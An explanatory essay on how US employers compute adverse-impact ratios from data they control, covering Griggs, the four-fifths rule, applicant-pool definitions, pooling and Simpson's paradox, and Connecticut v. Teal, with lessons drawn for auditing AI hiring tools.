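# How audited parties shape their own test data, and what this means for AI audits

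## How adverse-impact testing works

Adverse-impact testing checks whether a hiring procedure selects people from one group at a much lower rate than people from another. Employers in the United States have run these checks since the 1970s on written exams, diploma requirements and interviews, and some lawmakers now require similar checks of software that scores or rejects job applicants. The calculation is simple division, but the source of the data is a problem because the company being tested, the *audited party*, usually collects the data, decides how to sort it and does the calculation itself.

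Take a company that is hiring warehouse supervisors and screens applicants with an online reasoning test. It marks the test out of 100 and interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. In March 100 men and 100 women take the test, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women pass. A group's *selection rate* is the number of its members who go forward divided by the number the employer considered, so the rate is 50% for men and 40% for women. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group:

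40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is evidence of *adverse impact*. Adverse impact, which courts usually call "disparate impact", is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that is neutral on its face. The warehouse company's ratio is exactly 0.8.

Every number in that example came from the company. It bought the test, set the pass mark and recorded each applicant as a man or a woman. It counted as applicants only the people who took the test in March, which left out anyone who opened the application, saw the test and closed the browser. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78, and if one more had passed, it would have been 0.82. An outsider who sees only the published figures can check little besides the division.

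### Griggs v. Duke Power

The legal idea behind the calculation comes from a dispute at a power station. Until July 1965, when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (the federal law against job discrimination) took effect, the Duke Power Company openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor Department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in the plant's other four departments. On the day the law took effect, the company began to require a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests from new employees in every department except Labor. A few months later, it let existing staff without a diploma transfer to the better departments if they passed two tests, the Wonderlic, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett, which tests mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks near the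 national median for high school graduates, so the tests would screen out about half of all graduates. Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued.

The Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, without dissent. A lower court had found no intent to discriminate and had upheld the company's diploma and test requirements. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, left that finding in place but ruled for the workers because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". If a requirement shuts out Black workers, the employer has to show that it relates to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. A company vice president testified that the requirements were adopted because the company thought they would improve the workforce generally, but it had made no meaningful study of the question. White employees hired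 before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion. The Court objected to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment, in a passage included in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), but it did not forbid testing, and it said that Title VII guarantees nobody a job regardless of qualifications.

The Court put its figures for the disparity in a footnote, and none of them describes Duke Power's own applicants. For the diploma requirement, it cited the 1960 census, which found that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, a ratio of about 0.35. For the tests, it cited a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. In that case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included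 the Wonderlic and the Bennett, a ratio of about 0.10.

Duke Power could not shape those numbers, but they didn't closely match its own hiring. The adult men of a whole state are not the people who would apply for work at Dan River, and the other employer used a different set of tests. The mismatch hardly mattered with gaps that wide, but it could decide a case where the ratio was near 0.8. The federal rules that followed relied mainly on the employer's own records, which are far more relevant but are controlled by the employer.

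Duke Power also argued that its tests qualified under a Title VII provision permitting "any professionally developed ability test" that is not designed, intended or used to discriminate. Sellers of hiring software may find this defense familiar. Since 1966, the EEOC had held that the provision covers only job-related tests, and that a test author's claim to expertise does not by itself justify using the test. The Court agreed with the EEOC. It pointed to the Senate debate over an earlier version of the provision, when Senator Case of New Jersey warned that employers could give any test, good or bad, if a professional had designed it: "Discrimination could actually exist under the guise of compliance with the statute."

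### The three steps of a legal claim

Congress wrote the *Griggs* doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and some states have their own versions. The Texas statute, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* (2026), closely follows the federal wording. A claim can go through three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
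3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would have less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to use. Didech (2022), in *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*, treats this as a separate route to a violation, alongside a failure to prove business necessity.

Suppose one of the 60 women who failed the warehouse test sues. She has to connect the gap between men and women to the test itself, and a general complaint that the company hires few women is not normally enough. The company then has to show that a score of 60 is relevant to supervising a warehouse. If it does, she might point to a shift-planning exercise that picks equally good supervisors and passes more women.

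The second step has caused the most legal trouble. Spiropoulos's *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action* describes how courts after *Griggs* at first placed a heavy burden on employers and later moved away from it. *Wards Cove*, a 1989 case about jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, was the low point for workers. According to the opinion, which Justia publishes, an employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that it was wrong. They could still win by proposing a less harmful alternative. The 1991 law put the burden of persuasion back on the employer.

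A claim normally reaches the second step only if the first succeeds, so an employer whose figures show no disparity may never have to explain what its test measures.

### The Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) as a single set of standards for hiring tests and other selection procedures. The guidelines cover hiring, promotion, demotion and referral, but not recruitment. Under the guidelines, each employer should keep records that show how its procedures affect people of each sex and of listed racial and ethnic groups. If a procedure has an adverse impact, the agencies treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in one of a few other ways.

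*Validation* means evidence that a procedure measures or predicts job performance. The Guidelines recognize three kinds. A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. For example, the warehouse company might compare its supervisors' test scores with their later error rates. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures an underlying characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for success in the job. Whichever kind of study it uses, the employer should also look into suitable alternatives with less adverse impact.

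An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not have to do any of this, though the Guidelines encourage it to use valid procedures anyway. Whether an employer has to justify its procedure therefore depends largely on the impact ratio. At 0.82 the warehouse company can usually carry on as before, but at 0.78, a difference of two women's results, it can expect to have to produce evidence that its reasoning test picks good supervisors. If it doubts that such evidence exists, it has a strong reason to prefer the higher figure.

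The four-fifths rule is a guide to enforcement, not the legal definition of discrimination. Agencies "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and generally do not treat a ratio above it that way. The rule does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8, like the warehouse company's. The Guidelines also list exceptions for ratios on both sides of four-fifths.

A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women take the warehouse test, and 50% of the men and 42% of the women pass, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But 800 fewer women than men pass, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that size in groups that large.

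A larger gap, however, may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If three of five men and two of five women pass, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.67, but if one more woman passed, the rates would be equal. A special recruiting drive can also distort the ratio by bringing in female or minority applicants who are unlike the usual ones.

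Even a ratio well below 0.8 does not prove a violation, because the employer may be able to show that its test is valid. Federal agencies withdrew from disparate-impact enforcement in 2025 and 2026, but private and state-law claims survive (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

### The choices behind the figure

The warehouse company made at least six choices before arriving at 0.8. The Guidelines give some direction on each choice and leave the rest to the employer's *discretion*.

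| Choice | What the warehouse company did | What the Guidelines provide |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to count | Counted people who took the test and left out those who gave up earlier | An employer with many applicants may keep records for a sample, if the sample suits the applicant population and is large enough |
| What to pool | Used one job, one month and one hiring stage | Agencies usually start with the whole selection process for a job; if the numbers are too small, they may consider a longer period or similar use elsewhere |
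| Which groups to compare | Compared men with women | Employers keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups |
| Where to set the cut-off | Chose 60 out of 100 | A cut-off should normally be reasonable and fit normal expectations of acceptable proficiency |
| Which statistic to use | Divided one pass rate by another | The four-fifths rule applies, with exceptions that turn on statistical and practical significance |
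| Which result to report | Gave the figure for March | Employers keep their impact records available for inspection |

Words like "reasonable", "suits" and "large enough" leave a lot of room for judgment. If each of the six choices had just two defensible answers, the company could calculate the ratio in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Many of these calculations would give similar ratios. But when the ratio is close to 0.8, some could plausibly fall above that threshold and others below it, even if every data entry were accurate.

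There are good reasons to leave employers some of this discretion. The warehouse company may know that its website logged the same person three times, or that the March applicants were applying for two different jobs. A rigid rule that counted every log entry would produce a less accurate figure. But the employer, who knows the data best, also has the most to gain from a particular result.

Suppose 14 of the 200 people, 12 women and two men, never finished the test, and the company had counted them all as failures. If it drops them from the data, 50 of 98 men pass (51.0%) and 40 of 88 women pass (45.5%), so the impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

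Acme counts only people who finish a test as applicants. This is an honest judgment because Acme chose the rule years ago, before it had any results, and applies it to every job, including jobs where it lowers the impact ratio.

Birch calculated the ratio both ways and got 0.80 and 0.89. After seeing these figures, its managers found the arguments for leaving out unfinished tests convincing. They may well believe those arguments, but they might have found the opposite ones convincing if the figures had been reversed. This is convenient judgment. The results influenced Birch's choice of method, even though Birch has said nothing false and could defend its rule to an auditor.

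At Cedar, several of the "unfinished" tests were complete. The women had finished and failed, and an employee changed the log. This is deception.

An outsider cannot tell the three companies apart from the published number. To distinguish Acme from Birch, the outsider would need to know when each company adopted its rule and what other calculations it ran. To catch Cedar, the outsider would need the original test log. A ban on false statements would apply to Cedar but not to Birch.

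Acme's honesty doesn't make its figure right. If the test was badly designed for phones, and women were more likely to take it on a phone, then the unfinished tests are part of the harm, and Acme's consistent rule leaves that harm out of the figure every year. An audit therefore has to establish that the choice of method is justified, as well as that the company acted in good faith.

### Why the record matters for AI audits

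In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the central question of civil rights law, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, applies equally when software scores the résumés. Burrows also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. If so, auditors will have to rely more on outcome data for AI systems than they did for paper tests, because they can at least read the questions on a paper test. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain yearly impact ratios.

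Adverse-impact testing is a useful precedent because it applies a numerical check to data held by the party being tested, and many AI developers also hold the data used to test them. Employers, workers, agencies and courts have disputed how to do the calculation for some fifty years, often with the figures in the public record. Those disputes show which choices change a result and what it takes to catch someone making them for the wrong reasons.

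A hiring test produces a list of real people and a yes or no for each, but a general-purpose chatbot has no applicant pool and often no single decision to count. The 0.8 threshold may therefore be of little use in auditing a chatbot, even where the disputes over who controls the data are directly relevant.

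## Who counts as an applicant

An employer can change its selection rates without changing any hiring decisions. Each rate is the number of people selected divided by the number of applicants, and the employer usually decides who counts as an applicant. The people it counts make up the *applicant pool*.

Suppose 200 people from group X and 200 from group Y apply for a job, and the employer selects 60 from X and 42 from Y. The impact ratio is 0.70. The employer then reviews the applications it rejected, decides that 20 people from X and 60 from Y were "not basically qualified", and drops them from the count. The ratio rises to 0.90, although the same 102 people were selected.

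| Calculation | Group X | Group Y | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Only people with the basic qualification | 60 of 180 (33.3%) | 42 of 140 (30%) | 0.90 |
| The basic qualification by itself | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.78 |

The bottom row shows why the disparity shrinks. The overall ratio equals the ratio for having the qualification multiplied by the ratio among people who have it: 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.70. When the employer drops people who lack the qualification, it removes the 0.78, which is the factor below four-fifths, and leaves a ratio of 0.90.

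Whether the employer was right to drop those 80 people depends on what they lacked. If the job is nursing and they had no license, the employer could not legally have hired them, and 0.90 is the better guide to how it treats people it could hire. If the job is shoveling coal and they lacked a high school diploma, the case resembles *Griggs*. Duke Power could have counted only graduates as applicants, and its diploma requirement would then have had no effect on its figures.

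The employer in the example looked for the missing qualification only among people it had rejected, which is a warning sign. If ten of the 60 people it selected from X also lacked the qualification, it was not really a requirement, and all 80 belong back in the pool. Another warning sign is that the employer made its rule after seeing the result, as Birch did. But even a long-standing requirement that the employer applies to everyone can have an adverse impact, so it is safe to leave the 80 people out only if somebody calculates the ratio for the requirement separately.

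### From paper forms to résumé databases

The Uniform Guidelines rely on a count of applicants. The agencies that issued them explained the term six months later in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). They wrote that the precise definition "depends upon the user's recruitment and selection procedures", where "user" means the employer. In general, an applicant was someone who had indicated an interest in being considered, either on a form or orally, depending on the employer's practice.

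The agencies added that a person who voluntarily withdraws at any stage, formally or informally, is not counted in the adverse-impact calculation. Acme could cite that passage to justify leaving out people who didn't finish the test, but not those who gave up because it didn't work on their phones. The agencies also warned that an employer may have to justify standards that disproportionately discourage one group from applying.

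This loose definition worked when applying for a job took some effort. By the time of the EEOC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2004), one health care employer had reportedly received 300,000 online résumés in a year. A smaller company in Pennsylvania used to get 6,000 to 8,000 a year and was getting about 24,000 after it started recruiting online. It was unclear whether posting a résumé on a public job board indicated an interest in every employer that searched the board.

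The agencies proposed to count an online job seeker as an applicant only if the employer had acted to fill a particular position and the person had followed its standard procedures and shown interest in that position. In one of their examples, a printing company searches its own database for people with two years' experience and finds 120. Fifty of them want the job and complete the application steps, so the company has 50 applicants. People with less experience are not counted, so the company's own selection rates could not show whether the two-year requirement had a disparate impact. The agencies said that the requirement was still open to challenge, because Census or workforce data could show this.

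### The Internet Applicant rule

The Labor Department wrote a separate rule for companies with federal contracts. Its Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) enforced Executive Order 11246, a 1965 presidential order against job discrimination by contractors, and used their applicant data to decide which workplaces to investigate. OFCCP's *Obligation To Solicit Race and Gender Data for Agency Enforcement Purposes* (2005) defined an "Internet Applicant" as someone who meets four criteria:

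1. The person expresses interest in employment through the internet or related technology.
2. The contractor considers the person for a particular position.
3. The person's submission indicates that he or she has the basic qualifications for the position.
4. The person does not withdraw or otherwise indicate a loss of interest before receiving an offer.

Some employers' groups asked for general guidelines that would let each contractor decide when a job seeker became an applicant. OFCCP refused, saying it could not enforce the order if contractors had the final say on whether their records were good enough.

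The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to count only the best-qualified people as applicants, and gave the example of a hospital that needs an emergency room nurse. Fifty registered nurses with hospital experience respond. The hospital finds that 20 have worked in an emergency room, looks at ten of the 20, decides they are good candidates, and treats them as its applicants. Under OFCCP's rule, the hospital has 50 applicants, because a contractor "considers" a person as soon as it assesses the substance of a résumé against any qualification for the job. With a pool of ten, the hospital could pass over every Black nurse among the other 40 without affecting its selection rates.

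OFCCP also put conditions on the basic qualifications. The contractor had to advertise them or, if it did not advertise the job, write them down before it considered anyone. They also had to be objective, relevant to job performance, and noncomparative, so a contractor could require three years' experience but could not require someone to be among the five most experienced candidates. The employer in the example of groups X and Y would have failed the first condition because it came up with its requirement after rejecting people.

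Contractors still had wide discretion over who counted as an applicant. OFCCP gave the example of a contractor searching an outside database of 50,000 job seekers for a bilingual nursing supervisor. Requiring a nursing degree, state certification and fluency in English and Spanish cut the number to 10,000. Requiring three years in an emergency room cut it to 1,000, and requiring two years as a supervisor cut it to 75. Only those 75 could be Internet Applicants, though the contractor was free to stop at 1,000 instead. Each requirement had to be relevant to the job, which is a lower standard than business necessity.

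The order of the steps also affected the count. OFCCP did not accept employment tests as basic qualifications, so a contractor that used test results to narrow a group of 100 had to ask all 100 for their race and sex. If all 100 took the test but the contractor looked only at the results of the 50 who met its basic qualifications, it had to ask just those 50. A contractor with too many résumés could review a random sample or only the first 100, as long as the method did not itself produce a disparity.

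Three civil rights groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, objected that employers could use basic qualifications to manipulate the applicant pool and hide discrimination. OFCCP answered that its definition governed record-keeping and did not affect who could sue. It said it would review the qualifications and compare the pool with Census and labor market data. It also argued that counting unqualified people as applicants would lead it to investigate the wrong companies, because a company that received thousands of applications from unqualified people would look worse than one that turned away qualified people.

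That last argument is a good one for an agency with few investigators, but the safeguards were weaker than OFCCP made them sound. A contractor that searched an outside database had to record its search terms, but it had to keep résumés only for the people it considered who met the basic qualifications. In the nursing example, the contractor would have no record of the race or sex of the other 49,925 people. An investigator could test the requirements only against labor market statistics, which several employers' groups had told OFCCP were out of date and too general for specific jobs. OFCCP replied, correctly, that courts often accept such data, but the Census probably has no category as specific as bilingual emergency nurses with supervisory experience.

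President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, and OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the regulations under it, including the Internet Applicant definition, effective October 26, 2026. The rescission does not affect other agencies' use of the Uniform Guidelines, but the EEOC has listed the guidelines among the rules it intends to rescind, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Companies can still use the four criteria, but no contractor rule now prevents a contractor from counting the Chamber's ten nurses instead of OFCCP's 50.

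### People who never apply

Even a careful count of applicants misses people who read the requirements and didn't apply. Dianne Rawlinson applied to be a prison guard in Alabama, where a statute required guards to weigh at least 120 pounds and stand at least five feet two inches tall. The state rejected her because she weighed too little. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), she relied on national height and weight figures instead of data on Alabama's applicants. By those figures, the two minimums together excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men, for an impact ratio of about 0.6.

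The Court accepted the national figures, reasoning that applicant data might mislead because people who knew they fell short of the minimums might not apply. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would like to be guards, and one of the men and 41 of the women are too small. If 36 of those women see the minimums and don't apply, the state receives applications from 100 men and 64 women and accepts 99 of the men and 59 of the women. The share of women accepted is 0.93 times the share of men among applicants, but 0.60 times among everyone who wanted the job. When an employer publicizes a harmful requirement more effectively, fewer of the people it excludes apply, and the applicant data shows less of the harm.

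Justice Byron White dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on this point. He did not believe that women who want to be prison guards are a cross-section of all women, and he thought Rawlinson should have had to show that the height and weight minimums had distorted the applicant pool. He was right that national figures rest on an assumption, since women who seek the job may well be taller and heavier than average. But a rejected applicant has no list of the women who never applied, and Alabama offered no better figures, though it was free to do so. The EEOC followed the majority in its guidance on height and weight rules, cautioning that actual applicant numbers will often be the wrong basis for judging such rules.

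### Which labor market, and from what date

If people outside the applicant pool count, someone has to decide which of them to include in the comparison. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), decided the same day as *Dothard*. The federal government had accused a suburban school district in St. Louis County, Missouri, of intentionally discriminating against Black teachers. The choice of comparison group matters in the same way for claims of adverse impact.

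Hazelwood hired 405 teachers in the 1972–73 and 1973–74 school years, and 15 of them (3.7%) were Black. Whether 15 was a low number depended on the comparison:

| Comparison group | Black share | Black teachers among 405 hires at that share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | About 2% | 8 or 9 |
| Teachers in St. Louis County, without the city | 5.7% | 23 |
| Teachers in the county and the city of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 |

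The trial court had compared the share of Hazelwood's teachers who were Black with the share of its pupils who were Black, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. The government wanted to compare Hazelwood's hiring with the pool of qualified teachers in the area, including the city of St. Louis. The district wanted to leave the city out because its schools were trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black, which the district argued drew Black teachers away from the suburbs. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, would have included the city, and noted that about a third of the teachers Hazelwood had recently hired lived there. Hazelwood had hired eight fewer Black teachers than expected if the city was left out, and 47 fewer if it was included. Only the larger gap was clearly too big to be explained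 by chance.

The parties also disputed the time window. In 1973–74 only 22 of Hazelwood's 1,231 teachers were Black, or 1.8%, about half the share among its recent hires. But Title VII did not apply to public employers until March 1972, and the district had hired much of its staff before then. The Court held that the district could answer with its hiring record since that date. It sent the case back to the trial court without picking a labor market, along with a list of questions, such as how many of the city's Black teachers would have preferred to work in a district like Hazelwood.

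Hazelwood's opponent argued for the larger figure, 15.4%, rather than 5.7%. A company that audits itself can choose the smaller figure and the later start date, with reasonable arguments for both, and it doesn't have to disclose the larger figure.

### Sourcing and ranking tools

Recruiters increasingly start from a list that software has made. The agencies described early versions in 2004, including systems that pull a certain number of matching profiles from a database and forward them to the employer.

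In a hypothetical database, 500 men and 500 women all have the basic qualifications for a job. The software ranks them and shows a recruiter the top 100, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women. The recruiter invites 35 of the men and 15 of the women to an interview. If the pool is everyone the recruiter saw, both selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. If the pool is everyone the software ranked, the rates are 7% and 3%, and the ratio is 0.43. The whole disparity comes from the ranking, because the recruiter invited men and women at the same rate.

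OFCCP wrote the Internet Applicant rule with keyword searches in mind, but the rule would have worked rather well in this case. Software that scores a résumé against a job assesses its substance, so the contractor would have "considered" all 1,000 people. Ranking in the top 100 could not be a basic qualification, because it depends on how a person compares with the others. The contractor could not have defended the cut as a numerical limit either, because OFCCP allowed such limits only when they did not depend on qualifications. All 1,000 people would therefore have stayed in the pool, except any who had lost interest. Under the agencies' 2004 proposal, the pool would have been at most the 50 people the recruiter invited, because posting a résumé did not count as interest in a particular job.

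People whom the software never reaches are harder to count. Suppose an advertising system shows a job to 8,000 men and 2,000 women. One percent of each group applies, or 80 men and 20 women, and the employer hires a quarter of each. The ratio is 1.0 again, and none of these definitions would count the people who never saw the advertisement. Title VII covers recruitment, though the Uniform Guidelines do not. A woman who was too small to be a guard in Alabama could read the statute and know why she had not applied, but a woman who never saw the advertisement has no reason to suspect anything.

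The reasoning in *Dothard* points toward an outside comparison, which brings back the problem in *Hazelwood* of defining the relevant labor market. For a remote job, that market might be everyone in the country who does that kind of work, everyone with a profile on the platform, or everyone who searched the platform for similar jobs that month. The share of women could easily differ enough between these groups to move a ratio across 0.8. Census data might give a rough figure for the national workforce, but only the platform can count its own members and their searches, and it may also sell the ranking software.

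## Pooling jobs, sites and hiring stages

After an employer decides who counts as an applicant, it must decide which applicants to include in the same calculation. A company with two jobs, 20 warehouses or a four-step hiring process can calculate one impact ratio for everything or a separate ratio for each job, warehouse or step. Combining them, or *pooling*, can hide a disparity, create one, or reverse its direction.

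### Simpson's paradox

An employer has 1,000 applicants for two jobs, 500 from group X and 500 from group Y, and hires these numbers:

| | Group X | Group Y | Y's rate ÷ X's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 40 of 400 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 500 (18%) | 147 of 500 (29.4%) | 1.63 |

Group Y does worse than group X in both jobs but much better in the pooled row, where group X has a low impact ratio of 0.61. This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*. It arises because most of group Y applied for job A, which took 38% of its applicants, while most of group X applied for job B, which took only 9.4%.

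An investigator who saw only the pooled row would look for discrimination against the wrong group. With a different mix of applicants, the investigator would see no sign of discrimination. If 200 people from group Y had applied for job A and 300 for job B, and the hiring rates for each job had stayed the same, the employer would have hired 70 of them for job A and 21 for job B. The pooled hiring rates would then be 18.2% for group Y and 18% for group X, an impact ratio of 0.99.

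Pooling can also produce a gap where none exists. In an example from Mitratech, a software vendor, men and women pass a test at the same rate in each of two years, 50% in 2017 and 20% in 2018. But 400 of the 500 men took it in 2017, when the pass rate was higher, compared with only 100 of the 200 women. The combined pass rates are 44% for men and 35% for women, and the impact ratio is 0.795, just under the four-fifths threshold. That employer has a good reason to analyze the years separately, but employers also have an incentive to keep jobs pooled when the pooled ratio is favorable, such as 0.99.

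Thomas (2009), citing work by statisticians Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman, puts the chance of a full reversal in random data at about one in 60. That is not very reassuring for an audit, because the company may choose which jobs to combine after seeing the results. A ratio can also cross 0.8 without a reversal, as Mitratech's did.

### Samples too small to show anything

Keeping all the data separate can also hide evidence of a disparity. If a company has 20 warehouses and each hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.6 at every site, but the gap at each site is only two people, which chance could easily produce. Every warehouse manager can therefore point to the Uniform Guidelines' exception for small numbers. Across the whole company, however, 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women were hired. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 10,000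 tries.

The EEOC (1978) and the other agencies behind the Guidelines anticipated this problem. They may look at a longer period, or at results from elsewhere if the procedure was used there "in the same manner in similar circumstances". A company that wants to keep its 20 small samples separate can argue, with some truth, that its warehouses are not similar because one is in a city and another pays more.

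### Comparing within each job, then adding up

A *stratified* analysis deals with both problems. It compares the groups within each job or site, then combines the results instead of pooling the people. The standard method is the Mantel-Haenszel test, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease.

For each job, the test first calculates how many people the employer would have hired from group Y if it had hired both groups at the same rate. The employer hired 38% of all applicants for Job A, so the expected number from group Y's 400 applicants is 152. It hired 140, which is 12 fewer than expected. For Job B, it hired 9.4% of all applicants, so the expected number from group Y's 100 applicants is 9.4. It hired seven, which is 2.4 fewer than expected. The total shortfall is 14.4. If the two jobs are pooled, group Y appears to have 28.5 more hires than expected.

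The next step is to ask whether chance could explain the shortfall. The test statistic is

χ² = (sum of O − E)² ÷ (sum of V)

where O is the number hired from group Y in a job, E is the expected number, and V measures how much O would vary by chance:

V = x × y × h × (N − h) ÷ (N² × (N − 1))

x and y are the numbers of applicants from each group, N is their total and h is the number hired. V is 18.9 for job A and 6.8 for job B, so χ² = 14.4² ÷ 25.7 = 8.1. If the employer had treated the groups alike, a χ² that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

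The same method gives a combined ratio of selection rates. It weights each group's hires in a job by the other group's share of the applicants:

(140 × 100/500 + 7 × 400/500) ÷ (50 × 400/500 + 40 × 100/500) = 33.6 ÷ 48 = 0.70

This matches the ratio in each job. For the 20 warehouses, the stratified test finds a shortfall of 20 women (χ² = 15.8), which clearly shows a disparity that no single site could show.

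A company still has to choose what to stratify by and what to combine. DCI Consulting (2014) advises contractors to aggregate groups only if the people and the circumstances of selection are reasonably similar, and notes that applicants' qualifications and the state of the economy might differ. Circa, another vendor, recommends a combined analysis for jobs with similar skill sets or for several years of one selection process. Simple pooling is therefore safest when the employer used the same procedure and cut-off throughout, and either the success rates or the mix of groups hardly varied between the parts. Otherwise the parts need a stratified analysis. The same issue comes up when a vendor pools data from several employers, which New York City's Local Law 144 allows in some cases.

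Mitratech adds the condition that the trend should be consistently unfavorable to the same group, because opposite errors cancel. If one site hires 12 too few women and another hires 12 too few men, the total shortfall is zero, although both sites may have a problem. But an auditor should not require every site to show the same trend. If each of the 20 warehouses had a 50% chance of hiring any given man and a 30% chance of hiring any given woman, about two of them would hire more women than men by luck. A company that wanted to avoid a combined analysis could cite those two as proof of an inconsistent pattern.

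The most serious limitation of stratifying by job is that it treats the mix of applicants for each job as given. That is reasonable if people chose freely, but before 1965 Duke Power put all its Black workers in the Labor Department. In a department where everyone belongs to one group, the expected number always equals the actual number and V is zero, so analyzing Duke Power's promotions department by department would have shown no disparity. An employer or job platform that steers women toward job B is accountable for the steering, and only a comparison across jobs will show it.

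### Connecticut v. Teal

Hiring stages differ from jobs and sites because the same people pass through one stage after another, so a later stage can cancel the disparity from an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether that excuses the earlier stage.

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance had each worked as a provisional supervisor for almost two years. To keep the post permanently, they first had to pass a written exam. According to a U.S. Supreme Court transcript, the state's lawyer told the justices that personnel specialists had developed the exam with the department's own supervisors over the preceding year. In December 1978, 329 people took it. The four failed, so they could not keep the post permanently, and they sued in April 1979.

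More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the Court of Appeals described as an affirmative-action program, to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
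|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, out of all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The exam failed the four-fifths rule, and the state did not dispute this. It argued that only the bottom row, the "bottom line", mattered. Black candidates had done better than white ones by that measure, so the state claimed that there was no adverse impact and that it did not need to show the exam related to the job. The state had made the promotions counted in that row after the lawsuit had begun.

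Connecticut had some official support for this argument. Under the Uniform Guidelines, if the whole selection process for a job has no adverse impact, the EEOC and the other agencies usually will not expect the employer to examine or validate each component, and will not take enforcement action over one. The Guidelines make exceptions for a procedure that helps to perpetuate past discriminatory job assignments, and for requirements, such as height minimums, that courts have generally found unrelated to similar jobs. Most lower courts that had directly considered the question had also accepted the bottom-line defense. In Connecticut's case, the trial court ruled for the state, the Court of Appeals reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by five votes to four.

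Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids an employer to classify employees in a way that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. The four had lost the opportunity to compete when they failed the exam, and promoting 11 other Black employees did not restore it. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire mothers of preschool children. Although 75 to 80% of the people in the position were women, the Court had found that the rule violated Title VII unless the company could justify it as a genuine job requirement.

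The federal government had sided with Connecticut. It argued that the state had not "used" the exam to discriminate, because in the end the exam had not denied Black employees a disproportionate number of promotions. This was a new version of Duke Power's defense based on the ability-test provision, and the Court rejected it too. On the Guidelines, Brennan quoted the agencies' 1979 statement that the bottom-line concept "is not a rule of law". It guided the agencies' decisions about whom to pursue but did not affect what a worker could prove in court. A good bottom line could still help an employer accused of intentional discrimination, and Connecticut could still defend the exam by trying to show that it measured skills supervisors need.

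In *Connecticut v. Teal*, Justice Lewis Powell argued for the four dissenters that disparate impact is a claim about groups, which a worker proves with figures for the whole group. The workers who sued had used group figures for the exam, so in his view they could not stop the state from answering with group figures for the promotions: "they cannot have it both ways." Powell also predicted that employers would drop tests, pay for expensive validation studies or adopt "simple quota hiring", and that they might end up hiring fewer minority candidates.

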